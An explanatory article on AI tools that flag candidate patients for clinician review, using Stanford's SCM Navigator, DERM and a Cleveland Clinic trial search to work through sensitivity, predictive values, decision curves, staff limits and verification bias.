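# AI tools that pick out patients for clinicians to review: living with known errors

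## What does it mean for software to pick out candidate patients?

Hospitals use software to search records, scans and referrals for people who may meet a stated clinical criterion, such as needing a particular specialist, being eligible for a treatment or trial, or having a condition that cannot wait. A person the software flags is a candidate patient until a clinician (the reviewer) confirms or rejects the match. Every such tool misses some patients who meet the criterion and flags others who do not, and hospitals know this when they install it. How much these errors matter depends largely on who checks the flagged patients and whether anybody looks at the rest.

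### One tool, from chart to answer

Stanford Health Care in California runs a service called surgical co-management (SCM), in which hospitalists, physicians who specialise in looking after hospital inpatients, share the care of surgical patients with complicated medical problems. For example, a hospitalist might manage heart failure and insulin for a patient whose hip is being repaired by a surgeon. Someone has to go through charts to work out which of the next day's surgical patients need this care. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes SCM Navigator, the tool that now does the first review in neurosurgery, orthopaedics and ear, nose and throat surgery.

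The tool runs the day before surgery. It marks a case Negative from scheduling data alone if the procedure is outpatient with no planned overnight stay, the operation is away from the main hospital, or the patient belongs to an outside physician group. For the remaining cases, a large language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) receives the anaesthetist's pre-operative note, which may be up to thirty days old, and the patient's list of active medications.

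These come with a written rubric. Any one of ten criteria is enough for an Affirmative: a past stroke, heart failure, coronary artery disease, diabetes, hypertension, dementia, inflammatory bowel disease, a serious arrhythmia, current treatment with a biologic drug, or current cancer medication. Four weaker criteria, including an active cancer and a combination of three or more other serious conditions, produce a Maybe. Everything else is Negative. The model has to justify its label with a summary of the patient's problems, the number of the criterion and a direct quotation from the note. A second call to the model then sorts this answer into fixed fields. If that step fails, the label defaults to Maybe, so a technical fault sends the patient towards a human reader.

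The labels and explanations go into the hospital's electronic health record as a list of the next day's elective cases. The hospitalist compares each entry with their own reading of the chart and selects Yes (expects to co-manage the patient) or No, with room for a reason. They can overrule any label. The service goes on to see only 50% of the candidates its physicians confirm, according to *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Stanford platform the tool runs on.

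From 22 September 2025 to February 2026, SCM Navigator triaged 6,193 cases. It labelled 1,429 of them Affirmative (23%), 153 Maybe (2.5%) and 4,611 Negative (74%). Wang and colleagues count both Affirmative and Maybe as flags, because both should prompt a human review, so the tool flagged 1,582 cases, or about one in four. Hospitalists recorded a Yes or No for 1,077 cases, including 590 Negatives, which leaves 4,021 Negative labels with no recorded human answer. Some hospitalists may well have opened those charts without filling in the form, but we can't tell from the counts.

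### Three arrangements

SCM Navigator supplies a list of candidates to confirm. Hospitals also use patient-finding software to reorder a queue or remove people from one. These uses differ in what happens to the people the software does not flag.

Stanford's list also shows the patients the tool didn't flag, marked "Negative." A patient the tool missed can still get a hospitalist if the reviewer reads that row carefully or if the surgical team asks for help later.

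When software reorders a queue, a clinician still sees everyone, and only the order changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a legal category for such software in radiology in response to a request from the company Viz.ai. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) defines the category narrowly. The software alerts clinicians to a time-sensitive scan but "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and ordinary care stays the default for every case. Errors cause delays, and the FDA order lists two ways this can happen. The software can fail to move a diseased patient up, or it can push a patient down by moving others up.

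When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, an early alert lets a specialist remove it sooner and save brain tissue. If the software misses the same kind of clot in a second patient, that patient waits behind the first. *Evaluation of CADt Devices Using Queueing Theory*, by FDA researchers Samuelson, Chen and colleagues (2021), uses the mathematics of waiting lines to estimate how much time the software saves for diseased patients it detects and how much it delays those it misses. In the simulations, the software helped most when it moved up a small subset of a large number of scans in a busy department. This makes sense because moving a scan up saves little time if the queue is short or if half the other scans move up too.

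In rule-out use, nobody reviews the cases the tool calls negative. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified smartphone photographs of skin lesions from people whose family doctors have referred them urgently for suspected cancer. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the person leaves the urgent pathway with the result and advice on what to do if things change. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), England's health technology assessor, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), allowed the National Health Service to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. A clinic can also have a professional check DERM's output, but that is no longer rule-out use. NICE asks for this check for people with black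 or brown skin, on whom there is little data. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reported that the Berlin company Vara has since received EU clearance for breast screening software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them.

The line between listing candidates and ruling patients out is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Another Stanford tool screens inpatients for transfer to a unit for less severe illness and gives staff a list of candidates to confirm. Shah and colleagues credit it with sparing staff the manual review of about 120 charts a day. Since nobody opens those charts, the tool effectively rules those patients out. This is unlikely to do much harm, because a patient the tool misses just stays in the bed they already have. Leaving charts unopened could do more harm if the list were for cancer.

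### Four outcomes and what to divide by what

Each patient either meets the criterion or doesn't, and the tool either flags them or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for an invented tool used on 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom meet the criterion.

| | Meet the criterion | Do not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 270 |
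| Unflagged | 10 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is how often the tool flags patients who meet the criterion, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is how often it does not flag patients who do not meet the criterion, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Each is calculated only among patients with the same true status.

A reviewer with a list on the screen starts instead from the software's label and needs to know how likely it is to be right. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who meet the criterion, here 90 of 270, or 33%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged patients who meet it, here 10 of 730, or 1.4%. (Many papers report the negative predictive value, which is one minus the false omission rate.) Calculating any of the four measures requires knowing which patients truly meet the criterion. The judgement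 or test used to decide this is called the reference standard, and it can be wrong too.

If only 10 of the 1,000 patients (1%) meet the criterion, instead of 100 (10%), the same tool flags 9 of them and misses one, so its sensitivity is still 90%. Of the other 990, it flags 198 and leaves 792 unflagged, so its specificity is still 80%. But only 9 of the 207 flagged patients meet the criterion, so the positive predictive value drops from 33% to 4%.

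The general formula, with *p* for the share of patients who meet the criterion, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

This tool flags 90% of patients who meet the criterion and 20% of those who do not. A flag is therefore 4.5 times as likely for a patient who meets the criterion, so it multiplies the odds that a patient meets it by 4.5. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 22. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the second patient is still much less likely to meet the criterion because the starting odds were lower.

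The false omission rate also changes, falling from 1.4% to 0.13%. This makes the tool look better, although it still misses one eligible patient in ten. A tool that flagged nobody would have a false omission rate of only 1% in the second group. So for a rare condition, "99% of the patients we left out were fine" is almost no evidence that the software works.

Patients who meet real criteria are often about this rare. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a web page on the Stanford platform, lists a screen for inpatient hospice care that searches 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients. Used for this screen, the same invented tool would have a positive predictive value of about 7% if 10 patients were eligible and 24% if 40 were.

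NICE reports that 6% of urgent skin cancer referrals turn out to be cancer. In one real-world study it reviewed, the AI tool DERM had a sensitivity of 94.0% and a specificity of 73.3%. At those rates, 60 of every 1,000 people referred with one lesion each would have cancer. DERM would flag about 56 of them and discharge about 4 from the urgent pathway. It would also flag about 250 of the 940 people without cancer, so fewer than one in five of the people it flagged would have cancer.

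The arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity are fixed. How common the condition is doesn't in itself change them, but they do shift when the mix of patients or the way of measuring changes. In another study in the same NICE review, DERM's specificity was 45.0%.

### Errors that a hospital can foresee

A hospital can predict much of this error before the first patient goes through, because it follows from how the tool works.

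SCM Navigator uses only one note and one medication list. If the anaesthetist did not write down the patient's arrhythmia, the model cannot find it. The prompt instructs the model to answer no rather than guess when the documents do not support a criterion, and to mention that information may be lacking. A note from three weeks ago also leaves out anything that has happened to the patient since.

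The criteria also have gaps and contradictions. Wang and colleagues list chronic kidney disease and dialysis among the clinical criteria behind the tool, but the prompt in their appendix mentions neither. On a strict reading, a dialysis patient with no other listed condition is Negative even if the model applies the prompt correctly. The prompt also contradicts itself on hypertension. Hypertension is enough for an Affirmative, while "well-controlled" hypertension earns a Maybe, but only for patients who meet no Affirmative criterion. No one can strictly meet that second rule, because anyone with well-controlled hypertension has hypertension, so the model has to resolve the contradiction case by case. These flaws aren't unusually sloppy, since clinical judgement is hard to write down and any rubric short enough to use will leave something out.

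The tool also needs a threshold, which sets how strong the evidence must be before it flags a patient. A lower threshold misses fewer patients but wastes more of the reviewers' time, and a higher one does the reverse. For a Stanford tool that looks for infections of surgical wounds, Shah and colleagues chose high sensitivity and low specificity. Their target was for trained reviewers to confirm an infection in 10% of flagged patients, which means accepting nine false alarms for every real infection. SCM Navigator's Maybe label also involved a threshold decision. If the team had treated Maybe as a No, 153 more patients would have gone unflagged.

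Finally, the model can simply make mistakes, returning Negative even when it has been given a sentence that meets a criterion. Wang and colleagues found a few such cases. They had expected some errors, and their target before deployment was 90% agreement with labels from a careful chart review, which allowed the tool to be wrong in up to one case in ten.

### Why hospitals use them anyway

Health services use software to pick out candidate patients mostly because they don't have enough staff to review every case. Dermatology services in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent, for suspected skin cancer. According to a 2021 report that NICE cites, the English health service had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies. People with painful inflammatory skin disease wait while those consultants look at urgent referrals that are mostly harmless.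 At Stanford, the hospice screen saves 18 to 20 hours of chart review each day, according to the Shah Lab page.

Time savings like these need some discounting because, as Shah and colleagues concede, the minutes saved often come in fragments too small for other work. For the tool that finds patients to transfer, they estimate labour savings of about $100,000 a year and a much larger gain, $2.4 million or more, in extra revenue from freed beds.

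The other reason is that baseline practice, the way a hospital found its patients before it had the tool, also missed some. Stanford's physicians, for example, overlooked many eligible patients when they screened charts unaided.

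## When does a tool that misses patients still improve decisions?

When Stanford's physicians screened surgical charts unaided, they found 55% of the patients who were eligible for co-management and picked nobody who was ineligible. Wang and colleagues calculated this from 232 operations between December 2024 and April 2025. Two attending physicians and a medical student read each chart together, agreed on whether the patient was eligible, and compared their answer with the on-duty hospitalist's original decision. On the same cases, o3-mini, the language model that Stanford later put into use, found 91% of the eligible patients.

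A tool that misses 9% of eligible patients can still improve decisions, because baseline practice missed 45% of the same patients. But GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that the team tried in the same workflow, found only 23% of eligible patients, far fewer than the physicians did. Where clinicians already find 95%, even a tool that finds 91% is useful only if it catches some of the other 5%.

The Stanford comparison probably overstates the tool's advantage. The team refined the prompt on these same cases, so a fresh set of charts would have been a stricter test. The chart reviewers also sorted patients into the tool's own three categories, whereas the physicians on duty were deciding whom to see the next day. Some of the 45% may be patients with conditions such as mild hypertension whom a hospitalist thought the surgeons could manage alone. Still, it would take many such cases to close the gap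 between 0.55 and 0.91.

### Finding more patients than before

These figures set software working alone against physicians working alone, while the hospital uses the two together. Whether the combination finds more patients depends on four numbers:

- *s*, the tool's sensitivity;
- *r1*, the chance that a reviewer confirms an eligible patient whom the tool has flagged;
- *r0*, the chance that somebody finds an eligible patient whom the tool has not flagged;
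- *b*, the share of eligible patients that baseline practice finds.

The hospital finds a share *s* × *r1* of its eligible patients through the tool and (1 − *s*) × *r0* in spite of it. It therefore does better than before if:

*s* × *r1* + (1 − *s*) × *r0* > *b*

A hospital whose clinicians find 55% of eligible patients unaided might adopt a mediocre tool with a sensitivity of 0.6. If reviewers confirm 90% of the eligible patients it flags, they find 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all eligible patients. If clinicians still find unflagged patients at the old rate (*r0* = 0.55), they add 0.4 × 0.55 = 22%, for a total of 76%. If *r0* drops to 0.2 because clinicians take the absence of a flag as reassurance, the total is 62%. If nobody looks at the unflagged patients, it is 54%, slightly worse than having no tool.

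A tool that misses four in ten eligible patients can still be a large improvement, or it can do harm, depending on what happens to the patients it misses. There is evidence that clinicians become less watchful when a tool doesn't flag a patient, so 76% is a best case.

Rearranging the condition separates the gain from the loss:

*s* × (*r1* − *b*) > (1 − *s*) × (*b* − *r0*)

The extra patients found among those the tool flags are on the left, and the patients lost among those it doesn't flag are on the right. The tool flags 60 of every 100 eligible patients. The hospital used to find 33 of those 60 and now finds 54. Of the 40 the tool doesn't flag, the hospital used to find 22 and, with *r0* at 0.2, now finds 8. It has gained 21 patients and lost 14.

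In rule-out use *r0* is close to zero, at least until a patient comes back with symptoms, so the tool has to justify itself through flagged patients alone. The condition shrinks to *s* × *r1* > *b*. With the reviewers and baseline above, the tool needs a sensitivity of at least 0.61. A sensitivity of 0.91 clears that easily and finds 82% of eligible patients. But if the reviewers wrongly reject four in ten of the eligible patients on their list, the result is 0.91 × 0.6, or 55%, and the hospital is back where it started. (A tool that only reorders a queue costs patients time instead.)

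### Finding the same patients twice

The 76% figure is correct only if clinicians find the patients the tool misses as readily as they find others. Often they won't, because the tool and clinicians can both easily spot heart failure mentioned on every page of a chart, and both struggle to spot an arrhythmia mentioned only in one old letter. Suppose clinicians were already finding 85% of the patients this tool flags. For the overall baseline to be 55%, they must have been finding only 10% of those it misses. The hospital then finds 54% of all patients through the tool and another 4% without it, for a total of 58%. The tool adds 3 percentage points instead of 21, even though its sensitivity is the same.

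Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, measured this overlap at two hospitals in Sherbrooke, Quebec. They tested four models that predict death within a year. Alerts based on the models were meant to prompt physicians to discuss the goals of care with patients who had a poor prognosis and record whether those patients wanted resuscitation. Physicians were already recording this preference in 69% of hospital stays by patients who died within the year.

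Taseen and Ethier assumed that patients without an alert would still get the care they actually got, which is more realistic than the usual assumption that no alert means no action. They set each model to flag 10% of stays. The best model would have raised the 69% to about 80%, and the other three would have added five to seven percentage points. These are upper limits, because the calculation also assumes that every alert leads to a discussion and that physicians stay just as attentive to patients without alerts.

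The usual accuracy score was the same at both hospitals, even though the number of alerts needed to help one additional patient differed sharply. This score, called the C-statistic or AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. The best model scored 0.85 at both hospitals, but the first needed 4.4 alerts to help one additional patient and the second needed 11.0, because physicians at the second already recorded more preferences. The simplest model scored 0.77 at both, but needed 8.8 alerts at the first hospital and 114 at the second. Of the 456 alerts it would have sent at the second hospital in a year, four concerned a dying patient whose wishes nobody had recorded. A hospital that buys such a tool based on its published accuracy, without measuring how often its own physicians already record preferences,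 could end up with a result like the second hospital's.

### What a false alarm costs

The detection condition does not account for needless reviews. Stanford's unaided physicians picked no ineligible patients, so for them any false alarm from a tool would add a needless review. A hospital needs a way to weigh those reviews against the extra patients found.

Suppose a hospital decides that missing an eligible patient is as bad as *M* needless reviews. Reviewing a patient is then worthwhile if their chance of being eligible, multiplied by *M*, exceeds their chance of being ineligible. That happens when their chance of being eligible is above 1/(*M* + 1), which is called the threshold probability. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one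 high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, which means treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, used this reasoning to work out when a test is worth doing. They found that the patient's probability of disease has to lie between two limits, because outside them the result can't change the decision. Below the lower limit, disease would be too unlikely to justify treatment even after a positive result. Above the upper limit, it would be likely enough to treat even after a negative one.

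The invented tool from the previous section has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, so its flag multiplies the odds that a patient is eligible by 4.5, and the absence of a flag divides them by 8. If a miss is as bad as nine needless reviews, the tool improves decisions only in clinics where between 2.4% and 47% of patients are eligible. Below that range, even flagged patients aren't worth reviewing, and above it, the staff should skip the tool and review everyone.

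Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the same exchange rate into a score for a whole group of patients, which they called net benefit. With *TP* for true positives, *FP* for false positives, *n* for the number of patients and *t* for the threshold probability:

Net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The last factor, *t*/(1 − *t*), equals 1/*M*, so the score is the number of eligible patients found minus the number of needless reviews divided by *M*, the agreed rate for converting reviews into patients.

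Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are eligible, and the hypothetical tool flags 90 of them along with 180 ineligible patients. Its net benefit per 1,000 patients is 90 − 180/*M*. Reviewing everyone finds all 100 eligible patients but wastes 900 reviews, for a net benefit of 100 − 900/*M*. Reviewing nobody has a net benefit of zero.

| A miss counts as | Threshold probability | Net benefit of using the tool | Net benefit of reviewing everyone |
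|---|---|---|---|
| 2 needless reviews | 33% | 0 | −350 |
| 9 needless reviews | 10% | 70 | 0 |
| 20 needless reviews | 4.8% | 81 | 55 |
| 72 needless reviews | 1.4% | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 200 needless reviews | 0.5% | 89.1 | 95.5 |

In the second row, using the tool is worth as much as finding 70 eligible patients with no needless reviews. The tool is better than reviewing everyone if a miss counts as fewer than 72 needless reviews, and reviewing everyone is better above that. The limit is 72 because the tool leaves 730 patients unflagged, which avoids 720 needless reviews but misses 10 eligible patients. The tool also leads to 180 needless reviews while finding 90 eligible patients, so it is worth using only if a miss counts as more than two needless reviews.

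Hoessly (2026) proves in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that this holds for any tool. Acting on a tool's flags is better than acting on nobody exactly when the positive predictive value is above the threshold probability. It is better than acting on everybody exactly when the false omission rate is below that threshold. Here the false omission rate is 10 in 730, or 1.4%, which matches the threshold in the fourth row. Both limits change with the share of patients who are eligible. If only 1% are eligible, the same tool is the best choice when one missed patient counts as much as 22 to 792 needless reviews.

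A decision curve plots net benefit at every threshold, with a line for each strategy. The strategy with the highest line at a given threshold is the best choice for someone whose priorities match that threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures and includes one of this kind among the few that developers should always report. One reason is that a model can rank patients well and still lead to bad decisions. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten leaves its AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would then be told his risk was 4% and would not get a biopsy.

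Most published decision curves compare a model with treating everyone and treating no one, but the hospital may have done neither before. Suppose that ordinary care was already finding 55 of the 100 eligible patients with no needless reviews. If reviewers confirm all 90 eligible patients the tool flags and nobody finds the other 10, the tool adds 35 patients for 180 needless reviews. It is then better than ordinary care only if missing a patient is judged worse than about five needless reviews, compared with two in the table. By a similar calculation, only two of the four models in Sherbrooke had a higher net benefit than usual care. Of two models with nearly identical accuracy, one had a higher net benefit than usual care and the other did not.

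The figures for reviewing everyone are also too favourable, because they are based on a clinician recognising all 100 eligible patients among 1,000 charts. Stanford's physicians recognised only 55% of their eligible patients. If reading every chart finds 55 patients, it never becomes the better choice, however heavily the hospital weighs a miss, as long as reviewers confirm at least 61% of the eligible patients on the tool's shorter list.

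### When reviewers run out of time

A hospital that considers one missed patient as bad as 200 needless reviews ought to review everyone, but it may not have the staff. If it has the staff for only 270 reviews per 1,000 patients, it must choose which 270 to review. The tool's list includes 90 eligible patients, compared with about 27 in a random selection of the same size. The case for an imperfect tool is strongest here, where the hospital can't review everyone.

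Limited staff time also reduces the tool's benefit. If staff can review only 100 of the 270 flagged patients and take them in no particular order, they will reach about 33 who are eligible. The eligible patients they don't reach are missed, so although the software's sensitivity is still 0.9, the sensitivity of the whole process is 0.33. That is well below the 55% that clinicians found without the tool, so it helps only if ordinary care continues alongside it.

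In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) give formulas for realized net benefit, the net benefit that remains when resources are limited. One of their cases is a hypothetical model for admitting patients to an intensive care unit with three available beds. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of the benefit lost to the bed limit, but each false positive then did more harm.

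*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulation to show how large the loss can be. It modelled a plan at Stanford to offer advance care planning (a conversation about what a seriously ill patient wants from treatment) to inpatients likely to die within a year. An experienced palliative care nurse had read 178 charts without seeing the model's output and judged which patients the conversation would suit. The simulation drew on these patients for 5,000 days, with about nine admissions a day. In the best case, every patient whom the model correctly flagged got the conversation.

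With time for only one conversation a day, the hospital achieved just under half of the best-case benefit. With time for five, it achieved nearly all of it, because few days brought more than four suitable patients. Delays also reduced the benefit, because some patients were discharged before the conversation could take place. When a conversation took an average of two days to arrange, the benefit fell to about 75% of the best case, and at four days it fell to 62.5%. With time for three conversations a day, a two-day delay and one patient in ten unavailable for other reasons, the hospital lost about a third of the best-case benefit.

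The best remedy in the simulation was an outpatient clinic that reached half of the patients whom the ward had missed. It did more good than another daily slot on the ward, however many slots the ward already had. A hospital in this position would gain little from a more accurate model until it had somewhere to send the patients.

### Objections

A clinician might object that a missed patient and a wasted quarter of an hour don't belong on the same scale. Jung and colleagues faced this problem and valued each outcome by healthcare spending in the six months after discharge, because a randomised trial had measured it. By their figures, a conversation with the right patient saves $8,472 and a needless one costs $3,324, so missing a patient counts as much as about two and a half needless conversations. They concede that the conversations are meant to fit care to the patient's wishes, which spending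 does not measure.

Whenever a hospital sets a threshold, it weighs missed patients against unnecessary procedures, whether or not it writes down how many of one it would accept to avoid the other. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings*, a prostate study from November 2026, compared a risk model with a fixed rule based on a blood marker and the size of the prostate. Offering biopsy only to men whose predicted risk was at least 25% avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional significant cancers. Raising the cut-off to 30% avoided 65 but missed six more cancers. Of the 21 further biopsies avoided, six would have found a cancer, so the higher cut-off spares 15 men a needless biopsy, or 2.5 for each cancer missed. Anyone who prefers the lower cut-off is treating a missed cancer as worse than 2.5 needless biopsies.

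A hospital doesn't need an exact figure either. For the invented tool, it only has to decide whether a miss is worse than about five needless reviews but less bad than 72, and people who disagree about a great deal could agree on that. I expect the single scale to fail for a different reason, which is that it treats every needless review as equally bad. The twentieth false alarm of the day may do more harm than the first if it makes the reviewer stop trusting the list.

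Someone still has to choose the range. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the weighting as subjective and different for each clinician and patient. In Sherbrooke, Taseen and Ethier inferred it from what physicians did. Physicians recorded resuscitation wishes for 1.9 patients who survived the year for every one who did not, as if a miss were 1.9 times as bad as a needless discussion. This ratio probably understates how much they care about misses, because it is an average over everyone they spoke to, including patients who were obviously dying, while the threshold depends on the lowest-risk patient they would still approach. The ratio also depends on how much time physicians have, not only on what they value. Among patients with a recorded wish, most of those with a predicted risk above 10% to 15% did not want resuscitation, which suggests having the discussion at a much lower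 risk than the ratio implies. A threshold that low would have set off alerts for more than half of all admissions.

Defenders of decision curves answer that the graph shows every weighting at once. If one strategy is best across the whole range that reasonable people hold, they don't need to agree on a weighting. If the lines cross inside that range, the disagreement affects which strategy is best, and it helps to know where the lines cross. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* offers a way to elicit a decision maker's threshold from the regret they would feel after each kind of mistake.

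This answer works better for biopsies than for lists of candidate patients. A man considering a biopsy can tell his urologist which mistake he fears more. A patient the tool doesn't flag usually doesn't know the list exists, and the same threshold applies to everyone. The hospital is choosing for its patients, so it has more reason to involve some of them in setting the range and to record its choice.

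The last objection is that an average benefit can hide harm to individual patients. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a review from January 2026, argues that medicine treats individuals and that even a system with 90% accuracy will harm a nontrivial number of them. In the example above, where the hospital gained 21 patients and lost 14, those 14 would have been better off without the tool, and the benefit to the other 21 does not help them.

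Practice without the tool also harms individuals. The 45 in 100 whom clinicians used to miss matter just as much, though no software log recorded them. Rejecting the tool to protect the 14 means leaving the 21 unfound. This reply would be enough if chance alone decided who was in which group, because every patient would then be more likely to be found with the tool than without it.

An overall gain isn't enough when the losses fall on the same kind of patient each time. Suppose the tool's sensitivity of 0.6 is an average of 0.7 for three-quarters of eligible patients and 0.3 for the rest, perhaps people whose records are thin because they have rarely seen a doctor. For both groups, the baseline is still 0.55, *r1* is 0.9 and *r0* is 0.2. The hospital still finds 62% of eligible patients overall, up from 55%, but the share rises to 69% in the larger group and falls to 41% in the smaller one.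 A hospital can detect this by applying the condition to each group separately. It can then set a lower threshold for the group that loses, or keep finding those patients the old way.

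## How many patients does the tool miss, and how can anyone know?

The tool's sensitivity, which the calculations so far treat as known, is rarely known in daily use. It depends on how many eligible patients the tool left unflagged, and hardly anyone looks at those patients. Reviewers work through the flagged list, so they discover false alarms within a day, but they discover a missed patient only if someone opens the chart for another reason or the patient gets worse.

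A hospital can estimate how many patients the tool misses by checking some of the patients it didn't flag and scaling up the result. But a good tool misses few patients, so the check may find only two or three, and an estimate based on so few can be badly wrong.

### Correcting for who gets checked

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use an invented example to show what happens if researchers count only the people who had a biopsy. In the example, 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 have cancer. Counting only the biopsied patients, researchers would conclude that the scan seems to have detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and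 cleared 35 of 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

Both figures are wrong, because three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy but only a tenth of those with normal scans did. Most of the cancers the scan missed are among the 360 people who had no biopsy. This distortion, called verification bias, makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Researchers have often overlooked it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an older review that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

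The usual correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, takes four steps:

1. Among the flagged patients whom someone checked, find the share who meet the criterion. This is the positive predictive value, here 50 of 75, or 67%.
2. Apply that share to all the flagged patients. Of 100 people with abnormal scans, about 67 have cancer.
3. Do the same for the unflagged patients, using the false omission rate. Here it is 5 of 40, or 12.5%, so about 50 of the 400 people with normal scans have cancer.
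4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from these scaled-up numbers.

The scan now detects 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and clears 350 of 383 healthy people, a specificity of 91%. With *F* for the number of flagged patients, *U* for the number of unflagged patients, PPV for the positive predictive value and FOR for the false omission rate, the formula is:

Sensitivity = (*F* × PPV) / (*F* × PPV + *U* × FOR)

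The correction works because each of the two rates comes from only one group, either flagged or unflagged patients, so checking more flagged patients than unflagged ones distorts neither rate.

The correction assumes that, within each group, the patients who were checked are like those who weren't, which statisticians call "missing at random". This assumption would fail if the 40 people with normal scans had their biopsies because a doctor had felt a lump. They would then be more likely to have cancer than the other 360, and the correction would overestimate how many cancers the scan misses.

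### The Stanford counts

Wang and colleagues measured SCM Navigator's accuracy in use against the answers hospitalists entered on the form. Those answers cover 31% of the flagged cases but only 13% of the Negatives, so the published accuracy has the same problem as the scan, and they did not correct for it. The last column below and the corrected figures after it are a new calculation from the paper's counts.

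| Tool's label | All cases | Physician answered | Physician said Yes | Yes, scaled to all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 | 272 | 894 |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 | 12 | 35 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 | 19 | 148 |

Among the answered cases, the tool flagged 284 of the 303 patients whom physicians wanted to see, for the published sensitivity of 0.94. It left 571 of the other 774 unflagged, for the published specificity of 0.74. But each unflagged patient whom physicians wanted to see represents about eight patients, while each flagged one represents about three. After scaling, the tool flagged 929 of 1,077 eligible patients and missed 148. Sensitivity falls to about 0.86, and specificity rises to about 0.87.

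*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) gives a formula for the margin of error. The formula gives a range of about 0.81 to 0.92 for the corrected sensitivity, while Wang and colleagues published 0.91 to 0.96. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the 19 Yeses among the Negatives.

Wang and colleagues rechecked the charts and attributed eight of those 19 apparent misses to the physician or to a mistake in the form. If those eight are counted as correct Negatives, 11 misses remain, which scale up to 86, and sensitivity rises to about 0.92.

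All of this assumes that, among patients with the same label from the tool, physicians were equally likely to answer whether or not the patient was eligible. That assumption may be wrong, because a hospitalist who disagrees with a Negative has something to report and so may be more likely to fill in the form. But a hospitalist who trusts the label may never open the chart of a patient the tool has missed.

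Arifin and Yusof describe a method for this situation, which replaces the assumption with a guess at how strongly answering depended on eligibility. If all 19 Yeses are correct and physicians were twice as likely to answer for an eligible Negative as for an ineligible one, the tool missed about 75 patients and its sensitivity was 0.92. If they were half as likely, it missed about 288 and its sensitivity was 0.76. We can't tell from the counts alone which guess is closer.

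The tool also marks patients Negative in two ways. It marks some from scheduling data alone, and few of these patients can be eligible. It marks the rest after the language model has read their notes. If physicians mostly answered for the second group, scaling up from their answers to all Negatives overstates how many eligible patients the tool missed. Separate counts for the two groups would fix this.

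### A trial search at Cleveland Clinic

Unlike Stanford, Cleveland Clinic checked a random sample of the patients its tool had rejected. The hospital used the tool, Dyania Health's Synapsis AI, to find candidates for a trial in transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy (ATTR-CM), a disease in which deposits of a misfolded protein stiffen the heart.

Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes how staff first pulled the 1,476 records that carried a diagnosis code related to amyloid. The tool then assessed each one against the trial's 32 criteria and put forward 46 patients as complete, partial or borderline matches. Investigators reviewed all 46 and upheld 43. Physicians also read 200 of the rejected records and agreed with 198 of the rejections, so the hospital reported a negative predictive value of 99%.

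Even a 1% error rate matters here because it applies to a large group. Cleveland Clinic gives the number of rejections as 1,446, and 1% of that is about 14 missed patients. (Subtracting the 46 matches from the 1,476 records leaves 1,430 rejections, which also gives about 14. The clinic may instead have subtracted only the 30 patients whom the site could recruit immediately.) If the tool found 43 suitable patients and missed 14, its sensitivity was about 75%.

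Even that estimate is imprecise. With two errors in 200, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from 0.12% to 3.6%. The tool could therefore have missed as few as 2 patients or as many as 52, and its sensitivity, the share of patients it finds among those it should, could be anywhere from about 45% to 96%.

In the study's main result, the tool correctly answered 96.2% of 7,700 questions, 77 about each of 100 randomly chosen patients. That leaves an average of about three wrong answers per patient, and only 12 patients had none. Many wrong answers don't affect eligibility, but a single one on a decisive criterion is enough to reject a patient, so the accuracy figure doesn't narrow down how many patients the tool misses.

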